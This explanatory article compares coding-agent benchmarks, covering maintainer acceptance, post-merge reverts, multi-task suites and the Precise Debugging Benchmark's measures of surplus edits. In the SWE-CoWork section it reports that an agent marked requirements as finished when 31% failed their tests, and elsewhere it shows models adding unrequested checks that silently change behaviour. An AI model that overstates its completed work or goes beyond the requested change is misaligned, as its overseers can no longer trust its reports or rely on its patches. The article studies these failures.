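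The models are also out of date, since the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. No one appears to have directly repeated the review with 2026 models. *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes closest to measuring the same gap. Its benchmark adds typical reviewers' demands, such as the correct wording of an error message, to the usual tests. GPT-5.5 solved 74.9% of the tasks when judged by the usual tests alone and 52.8% when its patches also had to meet these demands. The 22-point difference is close to METR's 24, although no maintainer read the SWE-Gate patches.

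Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to accept a patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, together with the criteria for accepting a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that fails any criterion designated a blocker scores zero. Besides checking behaviour, the graders can limit which files a patch may touch, use a language model to assess readability, and check that the agent's own tests fail on the old code.

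One task is to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to standard error. The user sees the correct text, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there. The patch fails because one of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the new function.

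Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version with 34.3% on its 100 hardest tasks. On the harder second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, so the best models of late 2026 still often miss requirements that maintainers consider essential. The scores don't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the tasks are harder and the published scores don't include a result for ordinary tests alone.

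A patch that needs more work can still save a developer time. METR's early-2025 experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, but newer data in its February progress report (METR, 2026) suggest that recent models speed them up. METR now considers this type of experiment unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up.

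### What happens to agents' code after it is merged

The maintainers in METR's study made hypothetical decisions, so it can't show how the accepted patches would have fared after merging. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 real pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. Kraishan followed the merged ones for 90 days and counted how often a later commit (a saved set of changes) undid earlier work.

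| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Median lines changed | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people in reverts, and they did so in opposite directions. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. He also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate security problems, such as passwords written into the program. These appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests overall and 4.6% of people's, but in 9.5% of Claude Code's.

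Kraishan measured reverts indirectly, by searching only the file that a pull request had changed most and counting any commit whose message looked like a revert, so undoing someone else's change to that file counted too. The agents' and humans' pull requests also came from different sets of projects. The revert comparison covers more than 23,000 pull requests, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 projects that supplied the human ones. A low revert rate for Codex could therefore partly reflect the projects in which people used it.

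Kraishan's measure of further maintenance has a similar problem. It divides the number of later commits to the most-changed file by the number of lines in the original pull request. Three later commits score 6 per hundred lines for a 50-line change and 0.6 for a 500-line change. Claude Code had by far the lowest median, 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people, but its typical pull request was nearly ten times as long. Without dividing by lines, the difference was negligible.

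Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may keep the difficult ones for themselves. Kraishan names this as a confounder he can't remove with his data. The comparison includes only merged code, so reviewers had already filtered out many of the worst patches.

Later work suggests that such results depend heavily on the method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied Kraishan's maintenance measure to 2,802 merged pull requests from the same underlying dataset. Once they accounted for differences between projects, no agent differed significantly from people. They also found that people made 87.7% of the later commits that modified agents' code.

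Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects for up to a year. Agents' code was changed about as often as human code overall, but its rate of corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, was 46% higher. This finding is also uncertain, because when Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, agents' code needed more corrections when they classified the commits one way and fewer when they classified them another, and neither difference was significant.

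Xia and Miller also compared projects by how often they merged changes without review. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code. Review may catch problems that would otherwise need fixing later, but projects that skip it may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer experienced maintainers.

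## LongCLI-Bench, OmniCode and SWE Atlas: the same agents on different kinds of work

METR's maintainers reviewed only small changes to existing projects. Researchers have to test the same models on several kinds of work to see whether success at one carries over to another. An early attempt, HumanEvalPack, reused the 164 problems of HumanEval. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) inserted a bug by hand into a correct solution to each problem and asked models to repair it.

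The first problem is to check whether a list contains two numbers closer together than a given distance. The correct solution compares the absolute difference between the numbers with that distance. The faulty version leaves out the call to `abs`, so it treats every negative difference as small. Like all the inserted bugs, this one lets the program run but makes at least one unit test fail.

These are the pass@1 scores for Python, in percent:

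| Model | Writing | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 47.0 |
| WizardCoder | 57.3 | 31.8 |
| OctoCoder | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| OctoGeeX | 44.7 | 28.1 |
| InstructCodeT5+ | 37.0 | 2.7 |
| CodeGeeX2 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| StarCoder | 33.6 | 8.7 |
| StarChat-β | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| BLOOMZ | 15.6 | 16.6 |

Eight of the nine models scored lower on repair than on writing code, GPT-4 by almost 40 points. The four models that scored highest on writing code also scored highest on repair, in the same order. Below them the order changed, and InstructCodeT5+ fell from fifth place to last. Models often returned the faulty function unchanged or added new bugs.

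The training experiments in the same paper are further evidence that a model's ability to repair code can improve separately from its ability to write it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained StarCoder on several sets of examples, all of which improved its code writing by similar amounts. Its repair score rose much more when the examples included real code changes from GitHub, about a fifth of which were bug fixes.

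The size of the gap is less certain, because the two prompts contain different information. A model writing the function gets its description, while a model repairing it gets the faulty code and the tests and has to infer the function's purpose from them. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried a repair task with the description in place of the tests, which they call easier. The missing description therefore probably explains some of GPT-4's 40-point gap. GPT-4 may also have seen HumanEval's published solutions during training.

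### Three suites with larger tasks

HumanEvalPack's functions are a few lines long, and the models it tested are three years old. Three suites from 2026 test newer agents on whole projects.

LongCLI-Bench is the only one of the three that includes from-scratch tasks. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 958 computer science assignments and 50 workflows from research and engineering. They dropped the assignments that OpenAI's Codex agent handled well and those that were hard to grade consistently. This left 20 tasks in four categories: building a project from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and refactoring. The average task involves 104 files and more than 15,000 lines of code, and would take an expert over 1,000 minutes.

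Each task has fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. As in SWE-bench, an agent succeeds only if it passes all of them, but it also gets a step score, the share of steps it completed. Claude Code had the highest success rate, 16.7%, with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex followed at 15.0%. Each agent attempted each of the 20 tasks three times, so these rates represent ten and nine successes in 60 runs.

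The results tables pool the four categories. Separate scores would be little use anyway, because with about five tasks per category, a single task would move a score by about 20 points. The success rates are also low partly because Feng and colleagues kept tasks that were difficult for an earlier version of Codex, so the scores don't show how often agents fail at ordinary work.

OmniCode, the benchmark from Sonwane and colleagues, has 1,794 tasks in Python, Java and C++, drawn from 28 projects. They fall into four categories:

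- Bug fixing works as in SWE-bench.
- In test writing, the agent gets the issue and writes tests for it. The tests must pass on the reference patch and fail on every "bad patch", a plausible but wrong fix. Most of the bad patches are failed attempts by weaker models.
- In responding to review, the agent gets a bad patch with a review written by a language model, and has to correct the patch.
- In style fixing, the agent gets about nine complaints from a style checker. Its score is the number it resolves minus the number it newly causes, divided by the original number. The score is zero if any of the project's tests fail.

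Sonwane and colleagues ran five models in the same scaffold, SWE-agent. The Python scores, in percent, are:

| Model | Bug fixing | Test writing | Responding to review | Style fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.9 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.4 | 18.7 | 52.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.3 | 6.2 | 30.5 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1 | 14.0 | 29.9 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.5 | 4.0 | 17.7 | 19.5 |

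Bug-fixing scores were much lower in Java (31.2% at best) and C++ (19.6% at best) than in Python. The reference patches are also larger, adding an average of 75 lines in Java and 181 in C++, compared with 17 in Python.

The third suite, *SWE Atlas*, contains 124 questions about existing code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactorings, but no bug fixing. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues had professional engineers write the tasks, based on 18 open-source projects. Many of the questions require the agent to run the program. In one, the agent must explain why an email service sometimes routes a reply to the wrong user.

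A language model grades each answer against a checklist of yes-or-no items, and the agent must satisfy every mandatory one. For test writing, a script also replaces the code under test with a stub that does nothing. The agent's tests must pass on the real code and fail on the stub. GPT-5.4 failed this check on a function that processes email according to a rule. It tested the case where all the messages had already been read, but the correct result in that case is 0, which the stub also returned, so the test passed on the stub.

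A refactoring has to pass the project's tests and some new hidden ones. The checklist then covers what tests can't detect, such as whether the agent removed the code it was supposed to replace. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the requested function to a load-testing tool but left the old functions in place.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran the leading models both in their developers' own scaffolds and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The scores are percentages, averaged over three attempts:

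| Model | Scaffold | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 40.8 | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 36.3 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 40.3 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 36.0 | 43.3 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 33.3 | 36.7 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent | 30.0 | 36.1 | 29.6 |
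| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 16.0 | 31.2 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 13.5 | 29.8 | 34.0 |

### Whether the models keep the same order

Within a category, every model attempts the same tasks and is graded the same way. A hard category lowers all the scores but does not by itself change the order of the models, so the order is easier to interpret than the scores.

On OmniCode's Python tasks, the five models rank in the same order for bug fixing and responding to review, which is unsurprising because both categories use the same kind of issue and the same tests. The order changes in the other categories. DeepSeek-V3.1 overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 in test writing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from fourth in bug fixing to second in style fixing. Qwen3-32B is last in every category.

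Sonwane and colleagues measured how closely the scores in each category follow those for bug fixing. Averaged over the three languages, the correlation is 0.92 for responding to review, 0.76 for test writing and 0.51 for style fixing, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But the first two figures can be reproduced from the published scores only if Claude Sonnet 4.6 is left out, so they rest on four models. With four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Of the nine correlations for single languages, only the one for responding to review in C++ does.

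SWE Atlas covers more models and shows clearer differences. In the common scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are the top two in all three categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers less than half as many questions correctly as Claude Opus 4.6 but does at least as well at refactoring. Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5 score almost the same in test writing, at 30.3% and 28.7%, but GLM 5 completes 24.2% of the refactorings and Gemini 3 Flash 10.0%.

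Smaller differences could be chance. With only 70 refactorings in the suite, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 7 points if the three attempts at each task are independent. If all three attempts at a task always have the same result, the repeats add no information and the margin is about 12 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between. GPT-5.4 in Codex, for example, succeeded in 43.5% of all its attempts in the suite, but it succeeded all three times on only 29.2% of the tasks.

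In at least one model family, Claude Opus, every new release from 4.1 to 4.7 improved on the previous one in all three kinds of work, measured on 30 tasks of each kind. A model that clearly leads in one kind of work will therefore usually be good at the others. For models in the middle of the ranking, a score in one kind is a much poorer guide to performance in the others.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

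The scores can't show which kind of work is hardest for the models, because the categories also differ in many other ways.

One reason scores differ between tasks is that the tasks use different issues. DeepSeek-V3.1 resolved 56.4% of OmniCode's Python issues when given no review and 52.2% when given one. But only some of the issues come with a review, and the others were easier, with a resolve rate of 65.1%. When Sonwane and colleagues compared both set-ups on the same, more complex issues, reviews were no longer a disadvantage. The agent solved 22 Python issues only with a review and 20 only without one. In Java, it solved 15 only with a review and 4 only without.

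How strictly a benchmark grades the work matters at least as much. Test writing is by far the hardest category for most models in OmniCode's Python tasks, but in SWE Atlas it is about as hard as refactoring. The tests that models write for OmniCode have to detect several nearly correct fixes, while those for SWE Atlas only have to detect code that does nothing. If OmniCode had checked the tests only against the reference patch, DeepSeek's score in C++ would have been 43.8% instead of 25.0%. Similarly, if SWE Atlas graded refactoring by tests alone, every model in the common scaffold would pass 60 to 80% of the tasks, and refactoring would look like the easiest category.

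Style fixing is the only OmniCode category that gives partial credit, so its scores are not comparable with the others. The scoring formula also penalizes new errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 96.2% of the Python style errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 71.6%, but Claude scored higher because it introduced about 8 new errors for every 100 original ones, while Gemini introduced about 34.

Budgets and scaffolds can reverse a result too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads in OmniCode's Python bug fixing but resolves only half as many Java issues as DeepSeek. Sonwane and colleagues attribute the Java result to their limit of $2 per task, which Claude often used up before it produced a patch. Claude leads again if tasks without a patch are excluded, but excluding them favours Claude, since the tasks that exhausted its budget were probably among the hardest. In SWE Atlas, Claude Opus 4.7 scores ten points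 higher on refactoring than on test writing when it runs in Claude Code, but almost five points lower when it runs in mini-SWE-agent.

Writing new code can also be harder than changing existing code. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other AI agents that meet a set of requirements. The strongest coding agent averaged 19.1 when creating an agent and 31.6 when editing one, whereas scores in HumanEvalPack were higher for new code.

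A fair comparison would start from the same program for every kind of work. An agent could write the invoice function from a complete description in one group of runs, repair the version with `>` in place of `>=` in a second, and move the discount rule into a shared function in a third. All the runs would use the same description, scaffold and budget, and the same hidden tests would check the resulting invoices. The refactoring would also need a check that the duplicate rule is gone. Researchers would have to match the tasks by how long they take a developer, since correcting one character is less work than writing a function, and they would need hundreds of such programs to detect differences of a few points. HumanEvalPack comes closest to this design, but it gives the model different information for each kind of task.

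### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

Even for a single kind of work, the score depends heavily on whether partial success counts. On LongCLI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 50.7% of the required steps on average but finished only 16.7% of its runs. It also passed an average of 99.1% of the checks on existing behaviour, yet broke something in about 22% of its runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 caused regressions least often, in about 12% of its runs. Feng and colleagues suggest that it broke less because it accomplished less and so changed less of the code.

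The gap is even wider in a benchmark that simulates a software company. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, gives agents 101 assignments in 101 real projects. The agent starts with a short handoff note and must collect the requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. It then changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, reports that the reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines in 60 files on average, and that the agent has eight hours.

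The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests, but GPT-6 Astra completed only eight of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 only seven. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

Both figures can be true because an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. If an assignment has ten tests and the agent has an independent 63% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all ten is 0.63^10, or about 1%. In practice, complete successes are more common than this because one missing requirement can cause several tests to fail together, and some assignments are easier than others. If the 63% is an average over assignments, GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests in eight assignments and an average of about 60% in the other 93.

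The same arithmetic helps explain the result of a second experiment, in which the agents received all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments than before. With the extra information, it met many more requirements but still missed at least one in almost every assignment, so asking colleagues the right questions was only part of the difficulty.

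Xuan traced where Claude Opus 5.5 lost requirements. On average, 93% of its first questions went to the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that could be linked to a requirement, 56% failed because of the implementation, even though the agent had the information. Of the requirements it reported as finished, 31% failed their tests, so a manager could not rely on its handoff notes.

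GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, plays the colleagues, and real colleagues might volunteer more information or answer less patiently. This affects the communication results more than the completion rate, which stayed the same when no questions were needed.

Agents can often fix what they missed if someone shows them where the result falls short. When Feng and colleagues let agents see the test results and try again, for up to three rounds in total, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on LongCLI-Bench rose from 16.7% to 55.0%. A plan written by a person raised it slightly more, to 58.3%, although the paper's abstract calls the gains from test feedback marginal. The feedback came from tests that someone had already written for every requirement, whereas the agents in SWE-CoWork had to work out for themselves what was missing.

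## The Precise Debugging Benchmark: does the model repair a program or rewrite it?

A model can pass HumanEvalPack's repair tests by correcting the faulty line. Because the programs are short, it can also pass by ignoring the existing code and writing a new version. Rewriting takes the same skill as a from-scratch task and can work even if the model never finds the fault. The tests don't distinguish between the two methods, but the difference matters a lot to whoever reviews the change.

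*DebugBench* (2024), a much larger debugging benchmark, has the same limitation. Tian, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 insert faults into solutions that users had submitted to LeetCode. The resulting 4,253 programs, in C++, Java and Python, contain anything from an unclosed bracket to four separate errors. GPT-4 repaired 75.0% of them and GPT-3.5 62.1%. The researchers prompted the models to write out the whole program and checked it only against LeetCode's tests, so nothing discouraged a rewrite.

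Tian and colleagues also asked both models to write solutions to the same problems from scratch. Correcting syntax errors and undefined names was generally easier than writing the solution, while correcting logical errors or several errors at once was about as hard. Success at writing a solution was only weakly related to success at repairing a faulty version, with phi coefficients between 0.12 and 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This relationship is hard to interpret because a model that can write the solution can also pass the repair task by writing it from scratch.

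### How the benchmark creates faults with a known repair

Zhu, Chai and colleagues designed the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), or PDB, to measure what a model changes as well as whether the result works. They start from working programs in two code-writing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require software libraries. The single-line set takes four steps:

1. A script picks a type of fault, such as an off-by-one error, and decides whether to add, delete or replace a line.
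2. One of three models (GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) makes that change to a single line.
3. The script runs the tests and keeps the faulty program only if it fails.
4. The script combines up to four such faults in one program, at least three lines apart, so that repairing one should not affect the others.

The script records every change, so each of the 7,591 faulty programs produced this way has a known repair that touches only the faulty lines. Nine models attempted the programs, and Zhu, Chai and colleagues removed the 1,840 that at least seven models had repaired perfectly. Scores on the remaining 5,751 are therefore lower than they would be on a random selection of such faults.

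A second, harder set has faults that span several adjacent lines, some of them in whole repositories. For this set, the script also tries every possible partial fix of each fault and keeps the fault only if the tests still fail every time, so a repair has to deal with the whole block.

### Edit precision and bug recall

PDB scores each answer with two measures in addition to the tests. Edit-level precision is the share of the edited lines that the repair needed. Bug-level recall is the share of the inserted faults that the model repaired. In their strict form, they are

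precision = lines in the reference repairs of the faults the model fixed / lines the model edited

recall = faults the model fixed / faults inserted

To check whether the model repaired a fault, the script combines the model's edits for that fault with the reference repairs for all the others, then runs the tests. A model that repairs one of two faults gets a recall of 0.5, even though its own program still fails.

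Suppose that someone inserts two faults into the corrected invoice function. The total starts at 1 instead of 0, so every bill is a cent too high, and the discount line divides by 100 instead of 10, so members get only 1% off. A model returns this:

```python
def invoice_total(items, member):
    if not isinstance(items, list):               # added
        raise TypeError("items must be a list")   # added
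    total = 0                                     # corrected
    for price, quantity in items:
        if price < 0 or quantity < 0:             # added
            raise ValueError("negative value")    # added
        total = total + price * quantity
    if member and total >= 10000:
        total = total - total // 10               # corrected
    if total < 0:                                 # added
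        total = 0                                 # added
    return total
```

The model repaired both faults, so recall is 2/2, or 1. It edited eight lines where two would have been enough, so strict precision is 2/8, or 0.25. The shop records returned goods as negative quantities, so the new checks would make the program crash on every refund. The program still passes all the tests if none of them contains a refund.

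The strict formula would also penalize a sensible repair that is slightly longer than the reference. PDB therefore allows a tolerance of two extra lines per fault in the single-line set and one in the harder set. In the single-line set, up to three lines can count for each fault, but only if the model's repair needs them. The script checks this by looking for a smaller part of the edit that still passes the tests. In the example, one line is enough for each fault, so precision stays at 0.25. If a model rewrote 40 lines to remove the same two faults, at most six would count, and precision could not exceed 0.15.

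Recall is less reliable than precision for models that rewrite a lot of code. Zhu, Chai and colleagues inspected 240 imperfect answers by hand. Of those that passed every test, 16.5% had a recall below 1, usually because the model had moved or restructured so much code that the script could not match its edits to the faults. The tests show that those faults were gone, so a low recall can mean that the script missed a repair.

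### How the ranking changes

These are the results for the single-line set, in percent, ordered by the share of programs that passed the tests:

| Model | Tests passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0 | 45.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1 | 39.7 | 71.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 81.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.0 | 51.7 | 75.6 |
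| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3 | 65.8 | 77.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 64.8 | 56.6 | 72.7 |
| Grok-Code-Fast | 58.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pass the tests equally often, within the margin of error, but their precision differs by 32 points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking ranks first of the nine models on tests but eighth on precision, while Qwen3-Coder ranks seventh on tests and third on precision. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between test pass rate and precision is −0.2, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. The gap between GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also appears on the full set of 7,591 programs, where their precision is 50.3% and 78.1%, though removing the easy programs widened it.

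In the answers that repaired every fault and passed the tests but had imperfect precision, 66.8% of the problems were changes to correct code near the fault. Another 13.7% were correct but longer repairs, 9.8% were unnecessary checks, and 7.8% were complete rewrites. In most of these cases, GPT-5.1-Codex evidently found the fault and then kept editing, so its precision of 39.7% doesn't mean that it usually starts from scratch.

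The harder set includes newer models:

| Model | Tests passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 60.9 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 58.3 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6 | 37.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 65.3 | 50.5 | 62.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 62.3 |

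GPT-5.5 scores 8.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on tests but 16.9 points lower on precision. Opus 4.7 leaves almost a quarter of the programs failing, compared with about a sixth for GPT-5.5, so its higher precision doesn't make it the better debugger overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on both measures, so high test scores don't require low precision.

Zhu, Chai and colleagues emphasise that the gap in precision persists on this set, but the two rankings agree much more closely than before (rank correlation of about 0.84). The main exceptions are the two OpenAI models, and even there GPT-5.5 is almost 24 points more precise than GPT-5.1-Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 inserted the faults in this set and was also tested on it. That could have helped it, but the published results don't show by how much.

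*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), an independent study with a different kind of fault, found a similar contrast. It used fixed rules to insert one or two small faults into 400 BigCodeBench solutions, for example by replacing `<` with `<=`. It measured edits in tokens, the names, operators and punctuation marks that make up code. Excess distance is the share of tokens a model changed minus the share the reference repair changes, so 0 means no excess. Without an instruction to make small edits, Claude Opus 4.7 both edited less and repaired more than GPT-5.5, passing 91.8% of the tasks with an excess of 0.07, compared with 80.8% and 0.30.

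Surplus edits can be much larger than the necessary fix. One function needed a correction to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to validate the input, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. The one-line correction and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests.

### Asking for minimal edits

The prompts behind the PDB scores told the models to make minimal edits and not to write a new solution. When Zhu, Chai and colleagues removed this instruction for 500 programs, every model they tested became much less precise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell below 60%, and GPT-5.1-Codex's was below 20%. A developer who asks for a fix without this instruction can therefore expect larger changes than the tables suggest.

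Zhu, Lim and Kan also tested the opposite instruction. They compared 50 model settings with and without a clause asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". With the clause, the average excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The clause also raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. GPT-5.5's excess distance fell by almost half, but it was still more than twice what Opus 4.7 had without the clause.

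A restriction on editing helps a model pass tests, probably because unnecessary edits can break working code. Zhu, Chai and colleagues inspected failed answers and found that 39.2% had repaired every inserted fault but introduced a new one. *PAFT* (2026), a study of training models to make smaller repairs, gives a similar example. Changing one token would have been enough, but the model also rewrote the surrounding condition and moved a statement, and the tests failed.

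Models can also learn to make smaller edits without becoming better or worse at writing code. Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. Each successful repair scored 0.1 minus its excess distance, and each failed one scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. In a version of the experiment with one fault per program, excess fell from 0.089 to 0.024 while the share of successful repairs hardly changed. In the main experiment, the model's LiveCodeBench score moved only from 32.6% to 33.2%, so a code-writing benchmark would have shown almost no sign of a change that a reviewer would have noticed. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) also reports more precise repairs, with stable correctness, after training that rewards small edits.

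### Why test feedback did not help

Zhu, Chai and colleagues also let models revise their answers on 500 programs, for up to three attempts. In one version the models saw only their failed attempts, and in the other they also saw the tests and error messages.

Both versions raised the pass rate and recall, but precision usually stayed the same or fell. Precision was often lower when the models had the tests and error messages than when they saw only their earlier attempts. Claude Code, a full coding agent, was the most precise among the systems with access to tests, at about 50%.

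This result is weaker evidence about models' ability than it seems, because the models received error messages about what still failed but no feedback that an edit was too large. In the version without tests, the process also ended as soon as an answer passed, so a model with a working but bulky repair had no chance to trim it. Feedback from a reviewer, or a limit on the size of the change, might have had a different effect. In Zhu, Lim and Kan's study, a limit of three lines reduced the excess distance of one Qwen model from 0.123 to 0.024 at about the same success rate.

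### Memory and expert judgment

BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench are public, so a model might rewrite a program because it has memorized the original solution. To test this, Zhu, Chai and colleagues had a model rewrite the correct solutions in a different style before inserting faults. If the debugging models had been reproducing the published solutions, their answers should have differed more from the restyled programs, and precision should have dropped. Precision instead rose from 73.0% to about 76%, so memorization is unlikely to be the main cause of the surplus edits. The test isn't conclusive, because the restyled programs may also be closer to the style language models usually write in.

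The harder set offers some further protection, since its faults are new. The working programs behind them may still be in the training data.

Zhu, Chai and colleagues also checked whether precision matches human opinion. They asked programmers with more than five years of Python experience to rate patches from 1 to 5, giving higher ratings to more targeted repairs that preserved the intent of the code. The ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with PDB's precision, where 1 would mean that both ranked the patches identically. This is good evidence that the formula measures targeted editing, but weaker evidence that developers want targeted editing, because the instructions already favored it.

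### When a small edit is better, and when it isn't

Zhu, Lim and Kan put a more neutral question to three developers, asking them which repair was easier to review in each of 100 pairs of working repairs. In 94.8% of the pairs where a majority had a preference, the majority chose the repair with the smaller excess distance.

The greater danger is a change in behaviour that the tests don't cover. Zhu, Lim and Kan used GPT-5.5 to review 530 working repairs that changed far more code than necessary, and it classified 34.7% of them as altering the function's outputs or side effects. In one case, GPT-5.5 repaired a program that logs processor use, but also made it write a single list at the end instead of one record per line. The tests still passed, but any program that reads the log line by line would stop working.

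Even checks that look harmless can introduce bugs. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of repairs to regressions, describes a program that decodes position messages. The correct repair is one check that at least two bytes remain before the program reads a status value. A model added six checks. One of them skips the time field when the message is too short but leaves the field's bytes in place, so the program then reads part of the time as the status, and no test covers this case.

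PDB has some evidence of the same risk. Zhu, Chai and colleagues submitted 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests to LeetCode, which has more tests. LeetCode rejected four of them, or 1.85%. The rejected patches had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the others, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

A large edit isn't always a mistake. When Zhu, Lim and Kan audited 100 working repairs that changed much more than necessary, 17.7% of those they could classify were valid alternative solutions. In 1.9% of PDB's low-precision cases, the model also repaired a genuine fault in the original program. The benchmark lowers the score for these extra repairs, though a maintainer might welcome them or ask for a separate patch.

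A small edit can also be a poor one. In the invoice function, changing `total > 10000` to `total > 9999` repairs the discount, because totals are in whole cents. PDB would give this edit full precision, although the next developer will wonder where 9999 comes from. Replacing three copies of a faulty rule with one shared function takes more edits than correcting each copy, but saves work later. Precision measures how much code a model changed, so it can't show whether the program is easier to maintain.

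Sometimes the existing design is the problem. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) consists of one such case, the live collaboration system of the document editor Proof. The system kept crashing, and the company concluded that another patch would not be enough. Two senior engineers who rewrote it scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, although Opus 4.7 is among the most precise models in PDB. One project is not enough to rank models, but it shows that a preference for small edits is useful only if the model, or the person directing it, can recognise when a larger change is needed.

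When code has a local fault but otherwise works, a small repair is a better default than a rewrite. A rewrite is reasonable if the code is disposable, or if its owner has decided to replace the design and has tests that cover the behaviour users depend on. The prompts in PDB clearly describe a local fault in code that otherwise works, so the models it tested had no good reason to rewrite.

### Do inserted faults resemble real ones?

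The measures in PDB need a known minimal repair, and inserting a fault is an easy way to get one. But inserted faults may differ from those developers make. In an early pilot, Zhu, Chai and colleagues tried simple changes such as swapped operators, but leading models scored at least 90% on both tests and precision, so the researchers had language models write harder faults. This makes PDB better at separating models, but it also makes the size of the gap depend on the choice of faults.

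Zhu, Chai and colleagues offer a blind test as evidence that PDB's faults are realistic. Experts looked at 100 programs from PDB and 100 from DebugBench, and guessed whether each fault had occurred naturally or been inserted by a language model. They were right 55% of the time, not significantly better than chance. But GPT-4 had inserted the faults in DebugBench too, so the test included no natural faults and shows only that the two sets look alike.

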